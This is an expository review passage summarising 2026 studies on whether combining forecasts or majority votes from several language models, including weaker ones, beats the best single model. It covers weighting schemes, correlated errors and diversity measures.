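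Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Ten were large models that run on company servers, and five were small ones with 7 to 14 billion parameters. All had to answer from memory. Many of the events had happened before the newest models finished training, so those models might have known the outcomes. Douven therefore kept a clean set of 94 questions whose answers no model could have known.

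The table gives Brier scores. A forecast of 50% for every question scores 0.25. Douven fitted the last two methods on 160 older questions.

| | 208 questions, some possibly known | 94 clean questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.273 | above 0.264 |
| Plain average, ten large models | 0.254 | 0.312 |
| Plain average, five small models | 0.345 | 0.340 |
| Plain average, all 15 | 0.266 | 0.313 |
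| Fitted neural network | – | 0.264 |
| Fitted logistic regression | – | 0.241 |

On the 208 questions, the plain average of all 15 models' predictions narrowly beat the best model. The models' individual scores averaged 0.342, which was 0.069 worse than the best model's score, and averaging the predictions improved on that mean by about 0.076. Without the five small models, the mean score was only 0.047 worse than the best model's, and averaging improved on it by 0.066. The small models added useful disagreement, worth about 0.011, but they worsened the mean score by twice as much. On the clean questions, they made almost no difference to the performance of the averaged predictions.

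In the clean results, every plain average did worse than answering 50% each time. Averaging log-odds, the two-class version of averaging logits, did even worse, scoring 0.360 for the ten large models. This fits the earlier argument for averaging probabilities when members are weak and overconfident.

The logistic regression beat the best single model by at least 0.023, but beat the constant 50% forecast by only 0.009. Some of its gain must come from making the forecasts less confident, and Douven doesn't test whether recalibrating one model would do the same. But the regression also ranked events better. Across pairs of one event that happened and one that didn't, it assigned the higher probability to the event that happened 63% of the time, compared with 50% for the plain average. Making the average's forecasts less confident couldn't have improved its ranking. The evidence is weak, though.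 The regression was closer to the truth than the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its lead depends on much better forecasts on a few of them.

### Negative weights

The regression multiplies each model's probability by a fitted weight, adds the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Nine of the 15 models got negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. This can't happen with plain averaging, which gives every model the same positive weight.

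Giving a poor model a negative weight helps if its forecasts share a good model's errors but contain little of its useful information. In this invented example, both models' forecasts are 0.2 too high for events 1 and 2 and 0.2 too low for events 3 and 4, and the poor model's forecasts contain only these errors.

| | Event 1 (happens) | Event 2 (doesn't) | Event 3 (happens) | Event 4 (doesn't) | Brier score |
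|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| Poor model | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.29 |
| Plain average | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Good minus poor, plus 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

Averaging the poor model with the good one gives worse forecasts than using the good one alone. Subtracting the poor model's forecast cancels the shared error and leaves only the good model's information. The result may not be a valid probability. If the good model's forecast is 0.9 and the poor one's is 0.2, the last row's rule gives 1.2. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) clips fitted combinations of this kind back into the range from 0 to 1, while Douven's regression avoids the problem by compressing the total into that range.

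Douven also searched for short formulas that approximate the fitted neural network. The simplest useful one subtracts Claude Haiku 4.5's forecast from Gemini Pro's and applies the logistic function to the difference. It scored 0.243 on the clean questions, almost as well as the regression on all 15 models. The difference between two probabilities lies between −1 and 1, so this formula can only produce forecasts between 27% and 73%, and that narrow range alone would bring its score close to 0.25.

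According to Douven, the regression gives large weights to models with unusual errors rather than to accurate models. The size of a model's weight had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the independence of its errors and almost none (−0.08) with its own score. With 15 models, the 0.48 correlation is only suggestive. Weights fitted to 15 similar inputs on 160 questions can turn negative by chance, and a negative weight makes predictions worse if the shared error is absent from future questions. Douven leaves open whether the weights would be stable with other training questions.

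### Which forecaster is hardest to replace

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, studied stronger forecasters. They gave five models the results of a search for relevant information and asked them 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 forecasting tournament. Four were ordinary commercial or open models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5. The fifth was gpt-oss-120b, an open model the researchers trained further on other forecasting questions.

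The score is a rescaled log loss that gives 0 points for a constant 50% forecast and 100 for perfect foresight, so one point equals about 0.007 of NLL. Mixing GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored at most 0.6 points higher than the better of the two, because their forecasts were very similar. Adding the fine-tuned model improved the score by about 2.7 points, or 0.019 of NLL.

The researchers then scored every possible set of five forecasts with at most three from any one model. The best set had two forecasts from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. To measure each model's contribution, they excluded it and checked how far the best score fell. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the best score by 1.7 points, excluding the fine-tuned model lowered it by 0.6, and excluding either of the other two lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was only third best on its own, but its forecasts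 differed most from the rest.

This is a clear case of a model with a middling score adding more than the models above it. It isn't a test of truly weak members, since all five scores were within a few points of each other. Aitchison and colleagues also chose the best team on the same 113 questions they scored it on, and they give no confidence intervals. They present the best team's never relying on a single model as a finding, but their rules guaranteed it, because each team had five places and no model could fill more than three.

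Some of the gain from averaging forecasts is available with a single model. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with a search tool cut the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. To show that mixing models helps, a mixed team should therefore beat an average of repeated runs of one model, not just a single run. The comparison by Aitchison and colleagues partly tests this, because teams could include up to three runs of one model.

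### Pairs of weaker forecasters

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) test weaker members most directly in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. They took 70 language-model forecasters from ForecastBench, a public collection of forecasting questions, and arranged them into 16 groups whose members had all answered more than 1,000 of the same questions. In each group, they set aside the forecaster with the best Brier score and combined the others in pairs, using nonnegative weights learned on separate data.

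In 11 of the 16 groups, a pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest one, and in all 16 a pair came within 5% of the strongest forecaster's score. Pairs could succeed without a member nearly as good as the strongest forecaster, and adding more models didn't reliably help.

A group counts as a success if at least one of its about 70 pairs succeeds, so a typical weaker pair may well lose. Unlike plain averaging, the learned weights can also shrink or stretch the combined forecast. But in a control experiment, recalibrating individual forecasters couldn't generally explain the gains. Peng and colleagues also measured expected calibration error (ECE) and report that the improvements generally came with good calibration. Neither Douven nor Aitchison and colleagues measured calibration separately, so most of the evidence that mixing language models improves calibration comes from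 the study by Peng and colleagues.

### Shared mistakes in votes

The correct answer to a multiple-choice question can win with a minority of the votes if the wrong votes are spread over several options. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong option. On the HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered about 14,000 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

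Some agreement on wrong answers is expected because one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest. But better models agreed more on their mistakes, which is more worrying for anyone assembling a group. On HELM, a one standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement, compared with 2.2 for having the same developer. Picking strong models from different companies therefore doesn't ensure that they make different mistakes.

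In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models' majority vote was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help holds against the best model, but the vote beat 11 of the 15 members and was about 10 points more accurate than their average of 74.6%. Someone who didn't know which model was best would have gained from voting. The group also included several very weak members, two of them below 60%, and all votes counted equally. The researchers didn't test a smaller group or unequal weights, so their further claim that no way of combining the answers without labels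 could recover the lost accuracy goes beyond the evidence.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that any method that returns one member's answer can be no more accurate than the share of questions that at least one member gets right. Voting on the law questions fell far short of that limit, so the difficulty there was in recognising the right answer.

### Measuring diversity at equal capability

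As with image networks, diversity among language models is hard to separate from weakness. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Donghwan Kim, 2026) examines measures such as the share of questions that two models don't both get right. Two models that are wrong on the same 40% of questions score 0.40 on this measure, while two that are each wrong on a different 10% score only 0.20, even though only the second pair makes different errors. In groups of three language models, the measure had a rank correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with low average accuracy.

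Kim's study covers every group of three from pools of 20 to 30 models and compares its majority vote with its best member.

| | MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | MuSiQue (multi-step reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups whose vote beat the best member | 9.95% | 4.68% | 0.61% |
| Same, with the best member chosen on other questions | 16.2% | 12.8% | 3.4% |
| Link between disagreement and the vote's gain | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.59 |
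| Same link at equal capability | +0.29 | +0.25 | −0.13 |

Disagreement here is the share of questions that exactly one of two models gets right, which Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues called error inconsistency when studying image networks. Before adjustment, groups that disagreed more gained less from voting. After adjusting for the accuracy of the best member and of the average member, more disagreement was associated with larger gains on the two multiple-choice tests, though on TruthfulQA the association might still be zero. So disagreement looked harmful mainly because weak models produce so much of it. The MuSiQue figures are less useful because the models wrote free answers and the "vote" counts how many were right, which requires knowing the answer.

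Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured diversity using 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts rather than exam questions. They compressed the answers as files, since two answers that share a lot of structure take up less space when compressed together. They then repeated the measurement on scrambled copies to remove the part of this similarity that the answers' length and mix of characters would explain.

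The researchers picked the 200 most diverse groups of five models and compared their majority votes with those of other groups whose members were equally accurate. Averaged over ten benchmarks, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for the others, and 72.4 correct answers, against 71.6. On the remaining questions, no answer got three votes. Among pairs of models with equal capability and similarity of meaning, the more diverse pairs shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but the link was modest and clearly different from zero on only four.

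This is consistent with the law benchmark. Tieman and Markou compared one vote with another at equal member accuracy, while Manrique and colleagues compared a vote with the best of 15 very unequal models. Diversity can improve a vote by a point, and the vote can still do much worse than its strongest member. Chen likewise found that groups of diverse models did better than groups of similar models at matched quality, but that combining models rarely beat using the best one.

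### Errors rescued and correct answers lost

Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, works out when adding a weaker model to a stronger one raises accuracy. Let $r$ be the share of questions that only the weaker model gets right, and $d$ the share that only the stronger one gets right. The vote can rescue answers from the first group and lose them from the second. If it rescues a fraction $\alpha$ of the first and loses a fraction $\gamma$ of the second, then

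$$\text{change in accuracy} \;\approx\; \alpha r - \gamma d, \qquad d = r + \text{accuracy gap}$$

The second equation is exact and uses the same arithmetic that explained which weaker image networks helped a stronger network. The first equation leaves out questions that both models get right or both get wrong, where the vote seldom changes the result.

Ali tested ten open models with 20 to 31 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 24 times, and in each pair the weaker model's votes counted two-thirds as much as the stronger one's. On 3,000 graduate-level questions, voting corrected an average of 34% of the wrong answers it could have corrected and lost 17% of the right answers it could have lost. The example below applies the unrounded rates (0.338 and 0.165) to a strong model with 70% accuracy and two possible partners.

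| | Partner with 66% accuracy | Partner with 56% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the partner right ($r$) | 10% | 10% |
| Only the strong model right ($d$) | 14% | 24% |
| Answers rescued | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Correct answers lost | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| Change in accuracy | +1.1 points | −0.6 points |

Both partners correctly answer the same share of questions that the strong model misses. The second makes the average worse only because it is less accurate, so it could overturn more of the strong model's correct answers. At these rates, a weaker partner helps if the share of questions it alone gets right is at least about as large as the accuracy gap between it and the strong model.

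In the experiment, 20 of the 45 pairs were more accurate than their stronger model alone, by at most 2.7 points. The two strongest models were 69.0% and 67.9% accurate alone and 70.8% accurate together with equal votes. The comparison is fairly strict because the stronger model's own accuracy already comes from a vote over its 24 answers. Only 11 pairs gained accuracy on a second set of science questions, and only 7 did on 98 digital forensics tasks, where the average loss was 3.5 points.

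On the forensic tasks, the models differed widely in accuracy, but a weaker model could still help if its votes had a small weight. The best model alone was 31.1% accurate and its partner 22.4%. Accuracy fell by half a point when the partner's votes had a weight of two-thirds, but rose by 1.5 points when the weight was between a twelfth and a sixth, because the partner could then decide close votes but not overturn a clear majority. That gain comes from only two questions, so it illustrates the effect but is weak evidence for it.

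The same imbalance appeared at full weight in Kim's groups of three, where the other two members outvoted a correct best member 2.7 to 3.9 times as often as they corrected a wrong one.

### Training differences that these studies can't separate

In these studies, the effect of including weaker models depends heavily on how the models are combined. Equal votes tend to waste the useful information in a weak model's answers, which fitted weights can sometimes use. The studies provide much less evidence about which kind of training makes a model worth including.

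Aitchison and colleagues suggest that Grok 4 stands out because of distinct pretraining, but they didn't control its training, so this is a guess. They come closest to testing a new objective with their fine-tuned model, which they trained by reinforcement learning to forecast. But they didn't include its base model, the original gpt-oss-120b, so the fine-tuned model's forecasts could differ because of the base model rather than the new training.

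Kim, Garg and colleagues tried to explain shared errors statistically, using the models' developers, accuracy and, where known, size and design. These features accounted for 34% to 62% of the variation in how similarly pairs of models erred. The analysis did not include training objective, which is hard to add because some companies keep their methods private.

In Douven's study, the small models differ from the large ones in size, developer and how recent their training data are. Peng and colleagues define a "forecaster" as a model with its prompt and the information it receives, so two forecasters can disagree because they received different information.
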